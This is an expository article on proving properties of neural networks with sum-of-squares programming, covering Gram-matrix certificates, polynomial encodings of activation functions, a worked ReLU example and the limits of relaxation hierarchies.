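# Sum-of-squares verification of neural networks and the sampling quotient-ring method

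## What has to be proved, and what a sum of squares proves

Sum-of-squares programming is a method for proving that a polynomial is never negative. The square of a real number cannot be negative, so a polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and a computer can search for those squares. Control engineers have used the method since about 2000 to prove that physical systems are stable. Researchers later applied it to neural networks. These are functions that pass an input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and polynomial equations and inequalities can describe what many of them compute. The sampling quotient-ring method is a variant that shrinks the search by working only on the points that satisfy the equations and representing those points by a finite set of samples.

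### Two claims about a network

A small change to a network's input can cause a large change in its output. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, count this sensitivity among the greatest shortcomings of trained networks, since an attacker can look for such changes. A proof of local robustness rules out such changes for inputs close to a given one. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels an image u₀ as a seven. The proof must show that for every image whose pixels each differ from those of u₀ by at most ε, the network's score for seven stays above its score for each of the other nine digits.

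In general form, let π be the function that the network computes, U the set of allowed inputs and S the set of safe outputs. The claim is that π(u) lies in S for every u in U. Newton and Papachristodoulou take U to be a box and S to be a polytope, a region with flat faces, and treat one face at a time. For a face with direction c they look for the smallest number γ for which they can prove

γ − cᵀπ(u) ≥ 0 for every u in U.

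In the digit example, cᵀπ(u) is the score for another digit minus the score for seven. A proof with γ below zero shows that the other digit's score is always lower than the score for seven. Nine such proofs, one for each other digit, prove that the network is robust for that one image at that one ε.

The other kind of claim concerns a network that acts as a controller. At each time step, the network reads the state x of a physical system (the angle and speed of a pendulum, say) and outputs a control signal π(x), and the system moves to the state f(x, π(x)). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call this combined step g(x). An equilibrium is a state that g leaves unchanged. It is asymptotically stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. Its region of attraction is the set of all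 starting states from which the system converges to it. The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Proving stability therefore also means proving that an inequality holds throughout a region.

Testing can refute either claim but cannot prove it. One wrongly labelled image in the box is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network, but a million correct labels don't rule out an error on an untested image. Testing every image is infeasible. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so trying only the two extreme values of each would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, or about 10²³⁶. Simulating a controller is also limited because each simulation covers a single starting state and stops after a finite time, while convergence is a statement about the limit. A grid of tests would be sufficient with a bound on how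 far the output can move between neighbouring test points, but that bound is also a claim about every input and needs its own proof.

The scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this asymmetry. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

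### Polynomials, the sets they describe, and squares

A polynomial in the variables x₁, …, xₙ is a finite sum of monomials, each of which is a coefficient times a product of powers of the variables. Its degree is the largest sum of exponents in any of its monomials. A finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities defines a semialgebraic set, the set of points that satisfy all of them. The disc x² + y² ≤ 1 and the box of images around u₀ are both semialgebraic sets. A list of equations alone defines a variety, the set of their common zeros. Algebraists count complex zeros as well as real ones, so the variety of x² + 1 = 0 consists of the two points i and −i, even though the equation has no real solution.

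For many networks, the possible combinations of input, internal values and output form a semialgebraic set or fit inside one. Proving the robustness claim then means showing that a particular polynomial is nonnegative everywhere on that set. The stability claim has the same form when the system's dynamics and the Lyapunov function are also polynomials.

The simplest version of the problem has no constraints, so that the set is the whole space. Even this version is hard. Ahmadi, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Efficiency and Scalability of Sum of Squares Optimization*, point out that deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard already at degree four, so nobody expects an algorithm that handles every case efficiently. The way around this is to ask for more than nonnegativity. A polynomial p is a sum of squares (SOS) if there are polynomials q₁, …, qᵣ with

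p = q₁² + … + qᵣ².

Such an identity is a certificate: whoever doubts that p is nonnegative can expand the right-hand side and compare.

### How a matrix finds the squares

Take p(x) = 2x² + 2x + 1, and put the monomials up to half its degree into a column vector m(x) with entries 1 and x. Now look for a symmetric matrix Q, with rows (a, b) and (b, c), such that p = mᵀQm. Multiplying out gives

mᵀQm = a + 2bx + cx²,

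and comparing coefficients with p forces a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2. The eigenvalues of this matrix are (3 ± √5)/2, about 2.62 and 0.38. Neither is negative, and for that reason Q factors as LᵀL, here with L having rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Hence p = (Lm)ᵀ(Lm), which is the sum of the squares of the entries of Lm. Those entries are 1 + x and x, so

2x² + 2x + 1 = (1 + x)² + x².

Q is a Gram matrix of p. The converse also holds, since the coefficients of any squares that sum to p can be assembled into such a matrix. A polynomial is therefore a sum of squares exactly when it has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix, meaning one with no negative eigenvalues.

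The same calculation finds the best lower bound on p. Subtracting a number γ from p changes only the top left entry of Q, which becomes 1 − γ. The eigenvalues stay nonnegative as long as the determinant 2(1 − γ) − 1 is nonnegative, which means γ ≤ 1/2. At γ = 1/2 the certificate is p − 1/2 = 2(x + 1/2)², and p equals 1/2 at x = −1/2.

In this example the coefficients of p fix Q completely. That stops being true as soon as different pairs of entries in m have the same product. Parrilo (2000), in *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, works through the polynomial

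F = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴

with the basis (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂). The monomial x₁²x₂² is both the first entry times the second and the square of the third, so its coefficient −1 can be split between two places in the matrix. Putting all of it on the diagonal gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue, and the attempt fails. With a free parameter λ, the matrix has rows (2, −λ, 1), (−λ, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 2λ − 1), and every λ represents the same F. At λ = 3 the negative eigenvalue is gone, and

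F = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

The task is to find a good λ, and larger polynomials have many such parameters. Each coefficient of p gives one linear equation in the entries of Q, and Q must have no negative eigenvalues. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem for which numerical solvers exist. A bound γ can also be an unknown because it appears linearly in the equations. So can the coefficients of a Lyapunov function or of multipliers, which are unknown polynomials that bring the constraints of a set into a certificate.

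The Gram matrix is older than this use of it. N. Z. Shor had proposed sum-of-squares lower bounds for polynomials in the 1980s. Parrilo's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology turned the search for a sum of squares into a semidefinite program and connected it to theorems of real algebraic geometry about polynomials on semialgebraic sets. Lasserre's *Global optimization with polynomials and the problem of moments* (2001) derived closely related programs from the dual side, where the unknowns are moments (average values of monomials under a probability measure) instead of the coefficients of a proof.

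### The size of the matrix

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, m contains every monomial of degree at most d. The Gram matrix therefore has

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!)

rows and as many columns. With d = 2, ten variables give 66 rows and a hundred variables give 5,151. With d = 3 the same numbers of variables give 286 and 176,851. If many coefficients of p are zero, some monomials can drop out of m, but a polynomial without such structure needs the full matrix.

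Solving time grows even faster. Ahmadi and colleagues tested random polynomials of degree four, and the general-purpose solver SeDuMi took 4.2 seconds with ten variables and about half an hour with twenty, where the matrix has only 231 rows. Two solvers that exploit the sparsity of the equations took under five seconds on the twenty-variable problem but were less accurate.

These numbers matter for networks because the standard encoding gives each neuron its own variable. Li and colleagues say that SOS methods scale poorly, and they attribute this to the methods' limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation. They have a stake in the comparison, since members of the group develop the rival verifier α,β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network and splits the input box wherever the bounds are too loose. But α,β-CROWN also took first place in the 2026 competition,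 and the size formula alone supports their claim about scaling.

### Nonnegative polynomials without squares

Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and for these the search fails however good the solver is. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that all nonnegative polynomials are sums of squares in only three cases: one variable and any degree, any number of variables and degree two, and two variables and degree four. *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (Blekherman and Wesner, 2021) states the equivalent cases for polynomials whose monomials all have the same degree. Hilbert's proof produced no example of a nonnegative polynomial that is not a sum of squares. Theodore Motzkin found the first in 1967, unaware that the question was open. Olga Taussky-Todd, who had heard him describe the polynomial in a seminar, told him afterwards that it was the first example.

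Motzkin's polynomial is

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

It is nonnegative because the average of the three numbers x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, which is x²y². To see that it is not a sum of squares, plot the exponents of its monomials as points in the plane: (4, 2), (2, 4), (2, 2) and (0, 0). They span a triangle. If M were a sum of squares, the exponents of each squared polynomial q would have to lie in the same triangle at half the size, and the only whole-number points there are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). So each q would have the form

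q = a + bxy + cx²y + exy².

When q is squared, the x²y² term comes only from (bxy)², so its coefficient is b². A sum of such squares therefore cannot have a negative x²y² coefficient, but in M that coefficient is −3.

This argument doesn't depend on the constant term, so adding any constant to M, even 1000, still doesn't give a sum of squares. An SOS program therefore finds no lower bound on M, although its minimum is 0, at x = y = 1. In other cases, the program finds a bound, but one below the true minimum. Parrilo's thesis contains a related polynomial, x⁴ + x² + z⁶ − 3x²z², whose minimum is also 0 but whose best SOS lower bound is −729/4096, about −0.178. For a network, a gap like that would make the bound on the output valid but loose, possibly too loose to prove that a rival digit scores lower.

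In *Minimizing Polynomial Functions*, Parrilo and Sturmfels report that the SOS bound almost always equalled the true minimum in their experiments, which went up to 15 variables. However, their test polynomials were dense, containing every monomial up to the given degree. Polynomials from a neural network are sparse and highly structured, so the result is weak evidence about them.

Multiplying M by x² + y² + 1 gives a sum of squares, and since that factor is positive everywhere, M must be nonnegative. Emil Artin showed in the 1920s that a suitable factor, itself a sum of squares, exists for every nonnegative polynomial. Multiplying by a factor raises the degree and so enlarges the matrix, and Blekherman and Wesner note that the degree the factor needs is still not well understood. A user can keep raising the degree, but will often not know beforehand whether a certificate will appear before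 the computer runs out of memory.

If no Gram matrix exists, the polynomial may be negative somewhere, or it may be nonnegative but lack a certificate of the degree tried. In the competition's terms, the outcome is "unknown". Parrilo compares this to proving that a graph has no round trip that visits every node exactly once. If only one edge joins two halves of the graph, no such trip exists, but the absence of such an edge doesn't prove that there is one. Showing that a network is unsafe requires an actual bad input, which usually comes from a separate search. The semidefinite program can sometimes supply one. When the SOS bound equals the true minimum, Parrilo and Sturmfels can use the dual solution to find a point where the polynomial attains that minimum.

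## Writing a network and its property as polynomial constraints

A network that uses ReLU or tanh is not a polynomial function of its inputs. To verify it with a sum-of-squares program, the user gives each neuron's output its own variable and writes polynomial constraints that link this variable to the neuron's input. A neuron computes a weighted sum z = wᵀx + b of the previous layer's outputs x, then applies its activation function φ to get y = φ(z). The weighted sum is already a polynomial of degree one, so only the activation function needs to be encoded.

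The extra variables also keep the degree low. If every neuron squared its input, the output of a ten-layer network would be a polynomial of degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the inputs. With one variable per neuron, each constraint y = z² has degree two.

An encoding is exact if its constraints hold for precisely the pairs (z, y) with y = φ(z). An inexact encoding also admits other pairs. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting set as the graph of a multivalued function, which allows several outputs for the same input. A proof that the property holds on this larger set also covers the real network. But if the property fails at one of the extra points, no certificate exists, even if the network is safe.

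### ReLU, saturation and sign

The ReLU function y = max(0, z) has the encoding

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it at least as large as both, so the encoding is exact. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this encoding to write the robustness question for ReLU networks with only linear and quadratic constraints. When every neuron is encoded this way, each input determines the remaining variables uniquely, as Korda (2022) notes in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*.

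Controllers often end in a saturation function, which clips z to the range from −1 to 1. Korda's encoding is also exact but needs one more variable λ:

−1 ≤ y ≤ 1, λ ≥ 0, y ≥ z − λ, λ(y − 1) = 0, (y + 1)(y − z + λ) = 0.

Here λ is the amount by which z exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't.

Binary neural networks save memory by restricting each hidden neuron's output y to 1 or −1, the sign of its pre-activation z. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović et al., 2024) encodes the sign function as y² = 1 and yz ≥ 0. This encoding is exact except at z = 0, where both values of y satisfy the constraints, so a proof has to cover both.

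### Tanh and the logistic sigmoid

The graphs of tanh and the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) satisfy no polynomial equation, so inequalities have to enclose them. The value of tanh always lies between 0 and z and between −1 and 1, which gives

−1 ≤ y ≤ 1, y(z − y) ≥ 0.

The second constraint is a sector bound, which confines the curve to the region between two crossing lines, here y = 0 and y = z. The bound is loose, since at z = 1 it allows any output from 0 to 1, while the true value is about 0.762.

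In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Convex Optimization and Machine Learning for Scalable Verification and Control* (Shen, 2020), Shen adds two shifted sectors. Choose a height β between 0 and 1 and set α = β − tanh⁻¹(β), so that the line y = z + α crosses the tanh curve at height β. The slope of tanh never exceeds one, so the curve lies above this line to the left of the crossing and below it to the right. Hence

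(y − β)(y − z − α) ≤ 0,

and by symmetry (y + β)(y − z + α) ≤ 0. With the range written as y² ≤ 1, that makes four constraints in all. For Shen's choice β = 0.77, the allowed outputs at z = 1 shrink to between about 0.750 and 0.770. At z = 3, however, they still run from 0.77 to 1, around a true value of 0.995.

For the logistic sigmoid, Newton and Papachristodoulou start from the single sector (y − ½)(z/4 + ½ − y) ≥ 0, which they call very conservative. They instead use two sectors, one on each side of the curve's inflection point, which doubles the number of inequalities.

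A slope bound relates the inputs and outputs of a pair of neurons. For tanh, the difference between the two outputs lies between 0 and 1 times the difference between the two inputs. For the logistic sigmoid, the upper factor is ¼. A network with 100 neurons has 4,950 such pairs. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave slope bounds out because many of these pairs link distant layers, and their method gains its speed from constraints that involve only neighbouring layers.

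### An algebraic sigmoid

The other way to deal with tanh is to train the network with a different function. Shen proposes the algebraic sigmoid

y = z/√(1 + z²),

which has the same S shape and the same limits −1 and 1. She uses it in recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. Squaring removes the root and gives the exact encoding

y²(1 + z²) = z², yz ≥ 0.

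The thesis gives the same equation as τ² + τ²(wᵀs)² = (wᵀs)², where τ is the neuron's output and wᵀs its weighted sum. The equation alone allows both z/√(1 + z²) and its negative, and the inequality rules out the negative. At z = 0 the equation forces y = 0, so no incorrect solution remains there. Without the inequalities, a layer of ten neurons could have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different output vectors for a single input.

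The proof covers only the network that uses the algebraic sigmoid. Substituting this function into a network trained with tanh produces a different network and leaves the original unverified. Detailleur and colleagues accept the same restriction when they introduce semialgebraic substitutes for tanh and for softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation of ReLU.

### Inputs and properties

If each input xⱼ ranges from lⱼ to uⱼ, the inputs form a box, which can be written with either two linear inequalities per input or one quadratic inequality per input, (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0. A ball of radius ε around an input x̄ needs one constraint in total, ε² − Σ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² ≥ 0. Yang and colleagues verify binary networks on both kinds of set.

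A classifier's score for each label is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. The margin between a rival label and the true one is therefore a polynomial of degree one in variables already in the encoding. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The encoding can omit it because softmax doesn't change which score is highest. A bound on any other linear combination of outputs also has degree one. To verify stability, the constraints must describe the network at two successive time steps, which doubles the number of variables.

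A Lipschitz constant takes more work. It is a number L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all allowed inputs x and x′, which is the kind of bound that would turn a grid of tests into a proof. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, obtain one by bounding the gradient. The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, and they encode it with a variable v that satisfies

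v(v − 1) = 0, (v − ½)z ≥ 0.

For one hidden layer with weight matrix A and output weights c, the gradient is Aᵀdiag(v)c. If ‖x − x′‖ is the largest change in any single input, then L is the maximum of tᵀAᵀdiag(v)c over all allowed inputs and all t with tⱼ² ≤ 1. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the expression by another set of v variables and raises its degree by one. An earlier method required only 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. Chen and colleagues call this constraint much coarser, although it also works for activations with no polynomial description.

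At z = 0 the constraints allow v to be 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues warn that the chain rule can fail for functions with kinks, but they prove that their maximum is still a valid Lipschitz constant on any convex input set. It may not be the smallest. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1, but at x = 0 both v variables can equal 1 and the maximum is 2.

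### Bounds on each neuron

Before building the program, the user can compute, for each neuron, an interval [s, t] that contains its weighted sum z. Interval arithmetic does this layer by layer, taking the worst case for each incoming value separately. If t ≤ 0, a ReLU neuron always outputs 0, and if s ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the program doesn't need a variable for that neuron. For the remaining neurons, the interval shows that the output y is at most t, which can be written as the quadratic constraint y(t − y) ≥ 0.

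This last constraint is redundant in an exact encoding, since every point of the set already satisfies it. It still helps because a program of limited degree doesn't enforce every consequence of its constraints. The program of Raghunathan and colleagues treats y² as an unknown separate from y, and the interval constraint y² ≤ ty keeps that unknown from growing too large. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, the share of 1,000 test images they could not certify was at most 20 per cent. Without the interval constraints at the intermediate layers, it rose above 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that redundant constraints improve the lowest-degree bounds for binary networks.

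### A running example

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons will serve as the example from here on:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1.

The claim is that f(x) ≤ c everywhere on the square. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same network to show that bounding the two neurons jointly gives a better result than bounding each one separately. With y₁ and y₂ for the neurons' outputs, the complete encoding is

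- for the inputs, 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂² ≥ 0;
- for the first neuron, y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and y₁(y₁ − x₁ − x₂) = 0;
- for the second neuron, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and y₂(y₂ − x₁ + x₂) = 0;
- for the property, c − y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, which has to follow from the other constraints.

Both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so the user may add y₁(2 − y₁) ≥ 0 and y₂(2 − y₂) ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic alone proves only f ≤ 4. The true maximum is 2, because f(x) is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, none of which exceeds 2 on the square, and f equals 2 along the edge x₁ = 1. The claim is therefore true exactly when c ≥ 2, and a method can be judged by how close its proven bound is to 2.

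### Choosing an encoding and getting it right

The encodings differ in what they cost per neuron:

| Activation | Equations | Inequalities | Highest degree | Extra variables | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Saturation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | except at z = 0 |
| Tanh, one sector | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Tanh, three sectors | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no |
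| Algebraic sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Algebraic sigmoid with r | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |

The encoding in the last row lowers the degree by adding a variable r = √(1 + z²) for each neuron, defined by r² = 1 + z² and r ≥ 0. The output y then satisfies yr = z. For a network with 10 inputs and 40 such neurons, the degree-four encoding has 50 variables, and its Gram matrix can need up to 1,326 rows. The version with r has 90 variables, but its smallest program needs only 91 rows. If that program's bound is too loose, the next even degree takes up to 4,186 rows, and the original encoding would have been the better choice. For tanh, adding sectors tightens the set, but each sector also adds a multiplier to the certificate.

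Leaving out a constraint makes the set too large. The proof stays valid, but how much the bound loosens depends on the claim. In the running example, the two equations alone describe four planes, on which y₁ + y₂ equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁. Dropping the ReLU inequalities leaves the maximum at 2 but lowers the minimum from 0 to −2, so a lower bound on f would be badly loose.

A set that is too small is more dangerous because the proof then doesn't cover everything the network can do. Rounding can make a precomputed interval slightly too narrow. The sign function in the numerical library NumPy returns 0 at z = 0, an output that the equation y² = 1 excludes. In the extreme case, a typing error makes the constraints contradictory, which leaves the set empty. Every claim is true on an empty set, so the program could then certify even f ≤ −1. A quick check is to run the network on many inputs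 and substitute the recorded values into the constraints. Any clear violation exposes a mistake, but mistakes may remain even if the check finds none.

The property can also be wrong even when the set is right. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives the example of a system that doubles its state x at every step, so the equilibrium at 0 is unstable. Suppose the user asks for a nonnegative function V that decreases at each step from any state with x² ≤ ¼. The program has a solution, V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5, which has a local maximum at 0 and therefore decreases as the state moves away. A stability proof also needs a level γ for which the set of states with V(x) ≤ γ contains the equilibrium and lies inside the region x² ≤ ¼. No such level exists, because V is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, which are outside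 that region.

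## Proving a bound with multipliers

The encoding turns a network into a list of inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 and equations hⱼ = 0. Let K be the set of points that satisfy all of them, and let p be the polynomial that the claim requires to be nonnegative, such as c − y₁ − y₂ in the running example. A certificate for p on K is an identity

p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ + λ₁h₁ + … + λₛhₛ,

where every σᵢ is a sum of squares and every λⱼ is an arbitrary polynomial. At a point of K the terms with hⱼ are zero and all the others are nonnegative, so p is nonnegative too. The multiplier of an inequality has to be SOS because a negative factor would reverse the inequality. The multiplier of an equation can take either sign because on K it only ever multiplies zero.

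To search for a certificate, the user fixes a maximum degree for the terms, then solves a single semidefinite program whose unknowns are the Gram matrices of the σᵢ and the coefficients of the λⱼ. The program can also minimise c.

### One neuron by hand

Take a single neuron y = ReLU(x) with |x| ≤ 1. The claim is that 2y − x ≤ 1, which is true because 2y − x equals |x|. A certificate is

1 + x − 2y = ½(1 + x − 2y)² + ½(1 − x²) − 2y(y − x).

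Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. The first term is ½ + ½x² + 2y² + x − 2y − 2xy. Adding ½ − ½x² leaves 1 + 2y² + x − 2y − 2xy, and subtracting 2y² − 2xy leaves 1 + x − 2y. The inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 has the multiplier ½, and the equation y(y − x) = 0 has the multiplier −2. The proof doesn't need y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x.

The identity comes from substituting t = 2y − x. Since t² = x² + 4y(y − x), the ReLU equation is equivalent to t² = x². For any t, 1 − t = ½(1 − t)² + ½(1 − t²), and replacing t² in the last term with x² + 4y(y − x) gives the certificate.

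The claim can be written as y ≤ (1 + x)/2, which means that the graph of ReLU on [−1, 1] lies on or below the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). This line, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph on that interval. Many verifiers replace each neuron by its triangle and solve the resulting linear program.

### The running example

In the running example, write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the neurons' inputs, and set tᵢ = 2yᵢ − zᵢ. Because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁,

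y₁ + y₂ = x₁ + ½(t₁ + t₂).

On the square, x₁ is at most 1, so everything depends on how well a method bounds t₁ + t₂.

In the real network tᵢ = |zᵢ|, so ½(t₁ + t₂) is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. That is at most 1, which agrees with the true maximum of 2.

The triangle relaxation constrains each neuron separately. Each zᵢ lies between −2 and 2, so each triangle gives tᵢ ≤ 2, and the bound is 1 + 2 = 3. The linear program reaches this bound at x = (1, 0) with y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, although both neurons in the network output 1 there. In the network, t₁ reaches 2 only at two corners of the square, where t₂ is 0, but the relaxation allows both to equal 2 at once.

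The SOS program does link them. The ReLU equations give tᵢ² = zᵢ², and therefore

t₁² + t₂² = z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. The bound is thus 1 + √2, about 2.414. With hᵢ = yᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ), the certificate is

1 + √2 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − x₁)² + (√2/8)[(√2 − t₁)² + (√2 − t₂)²] + (½ + √2/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²) − (√2/2)(h₁ + h₂).

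Substituting tᵢ² = zᵢ² + 4hᵢ cancels all the quadratic terms. No term has degree above two, and each constraint's multiplier is a constant. This is the first level of a hierarchy in which level ω allows terms of degree up to 2ω.

### Why the first level stops at 1 + √2

The averages of all monomials of degree at most two over several points form a moment matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. If the average of each gᵢ is nonnegative and the average of each hⱼ is zero, averaging both sides of a first-level certificate shows that c is at least the average of y₁ + y₂. So if one such matrix gives y₁ + y₂ an average of 1 + √2, no first-level certificate can prove a bound below 1 + √2.

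Two points with equal weight are enough. In the order (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂), they are

(1, 1, 1 + √2/2, √2/2) and (1, −1, √2/2, 1 + √2/2).

With s = (1 + √2)/2, about 1.207, their moment matrix is

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | s | s |
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | s | s |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −½ |
| **y₁** | s | s | ½ | s + ½ | s |
| **y₂** | s | s | −½ | s | s + ½ |

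The top row gives an average of 2s = 1 + √2 for y₁ + y₂. Neither point is possible in the network. At the first point, z₁ is 2 but y₁ is only about 1.707, so h₁ = −½. At the second, z₁ is 0 but y₁ is about 0.707, so h₁ = +½. The two errors cancel, and the first level requires only that the average of h₁ be zero.

Raghunathan and colleagues derived their relaxation from this side of the problem. They collect 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs in a vector v and form the rank-one matrix P = vvᵀ. All the constraints are linear in the entries of P. Only the rank-one condition is nonconvex, so they drop it and keep the condition that P has no negative eigenvalues. Their P is the moment matrix, and the first-level certificate is the dual of their program. DeepSDP, a 2019 verifier by Fazlyab and colleagues, searches for the multipliers instead. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) explain in *Tight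 Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that DeepSDP is also the dual of such a relaxation.

For a single neuron the semidefinite relaxation has no advantage over the triangle. If the input lies between l and u, the input constraint bounds the average of x² by (l + u)x − lu, where x now stands for the average input. The average of t² has the same bound, so the largest possible y is

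½(x + √((l + u)x − lu)).

This curve meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between, unless l = −u, in which case the two coincide. On the interval from −1 to 3, for example, the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to 1.618 at x = 1, while the triangle allows them only up to 1.5.

The advantage comes from many neurons that share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer with d inputs between −1 and 1, m neurons, random weights of ±1 and an output that sums the neurons. The linear program's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the linear program's bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound like d^1.5. The proof doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to compare the bounds for a network of a particular size. The proof uses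 the general bound √d‖W‖‖c‖, where W is the weight matrix and c the vector of output weights. In the running example this bound is 2√2, about 2.83, so the relaxation can give a tighter bound than the theorem suggests.

### Raising the degree

A higher level allows more multipliers, so its bound is never worse. The bounds approach the true maximum as the level rises if the Archimedean condition holds, meaning that for some number N, the polynomial N minus the sum of the squares of all variables has a certificate of the form above. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that every polynomial that is strictly positive on K then has a certificate. The condition implies that K is bounded, and N = 6 satisfies it in the running example. If a bounded K doesn't meet the condition, the user can add an inequality defining a ball that contains K, with a radius from interval arithmetic.

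For the running example, the theorem guarantees a certificate for every c above 2. It does not cover c = 2, because 2 − y₁ − y₂ is zero along the edge x₁ = 1 and so is not strictly positive. No certificate of any degree proves f ≤ 2. Consider the point x₁ = x₂ = 1, y₁ = 2, y₂ = s, where s is now a small positive number. All the inequalities and the first neuron's equation hold there, while h₂ = s² and 2 − y₁ − y₂ = −s. A certificate is an identity and must hold outside K as well, so −s would have to equal a nonnegative number plus λ₂s². Then λ₂ ≤ −1/s for every small s, which is impossible for a polynomial.

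For a bound just above 2, c = 2 + δ, taking s = 2δ in the same calculation gives λ₂ ≤ −1/(4δ) at that point. A proof of f ≤ 2.01 therefore needs a multiplier that falls to −25 or below somewhere, and a proof of f ≤ 2.001 needs one that falls to −250 or below. Robustness proofs usually have some slack in the bound, because a robust classifier's worst margin is strictly below zero. The exact maximum may have no certificate, so a user who asks for it may wait without getting a result.

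Mathematicians have also bounded the degree that a given accuracy ε requires. The first general bound grew exponentially in a power of 1/ε, according to the survey in *The Effective Lasserre's Perturbative Positivstellensatz* (2026). Baldi and Mourrain (2021) replaced it with a polynomial bound in *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation*. Its exponent depends on how the constraints behave near the boundary of K. The most favourable case requires that the constraints that hold with equality have linearly independent gradients. A ReLU neuron violates this condition wherever its input can be zero, because y(y − z) has zero gradient at y = z = 0. The proof above that c = 2 is out of reach uses such a point.

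For a plain hypercube the known degree bound is proportional to 1/ε, but even that degree is too high for computers to handle on most networks. The running example needs a matrix with 5 rows at the first level, 15 at the second and 35 at the third. A network with 50 variables needs 51, 1,326 and 23,426 rows. *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy* (2024) notes that current computers restrict the method to low degrees even on medium-sized problems. Convergence is therefore a reason to try the next level when it fits in memory, but users can't predict from it which level will succeed.

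### When the first level is exact

A relaxation is tight when its bound equals the true optimum. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, also requires the solution to be unique and to have rank one, so that the user can read the optimal input from the matrix. Zhang studies the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues on a modified attack problem, which is to find the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the network's output within a radius ρ of a target output ẑ.

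For one neuron, Zhang determines exactly when the relaxation is loose. With ẑ = 1 and a negative x̂, this happens if and only if 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. For example, if x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.8, the output has to reach 0.2, so the input has to move from −1 to 0.2, a distance of 1.2. The relaxation gives a lower bound of only √1.08, about 1.04. At ρ = 0.4, it gives the correct distance, 1.6.

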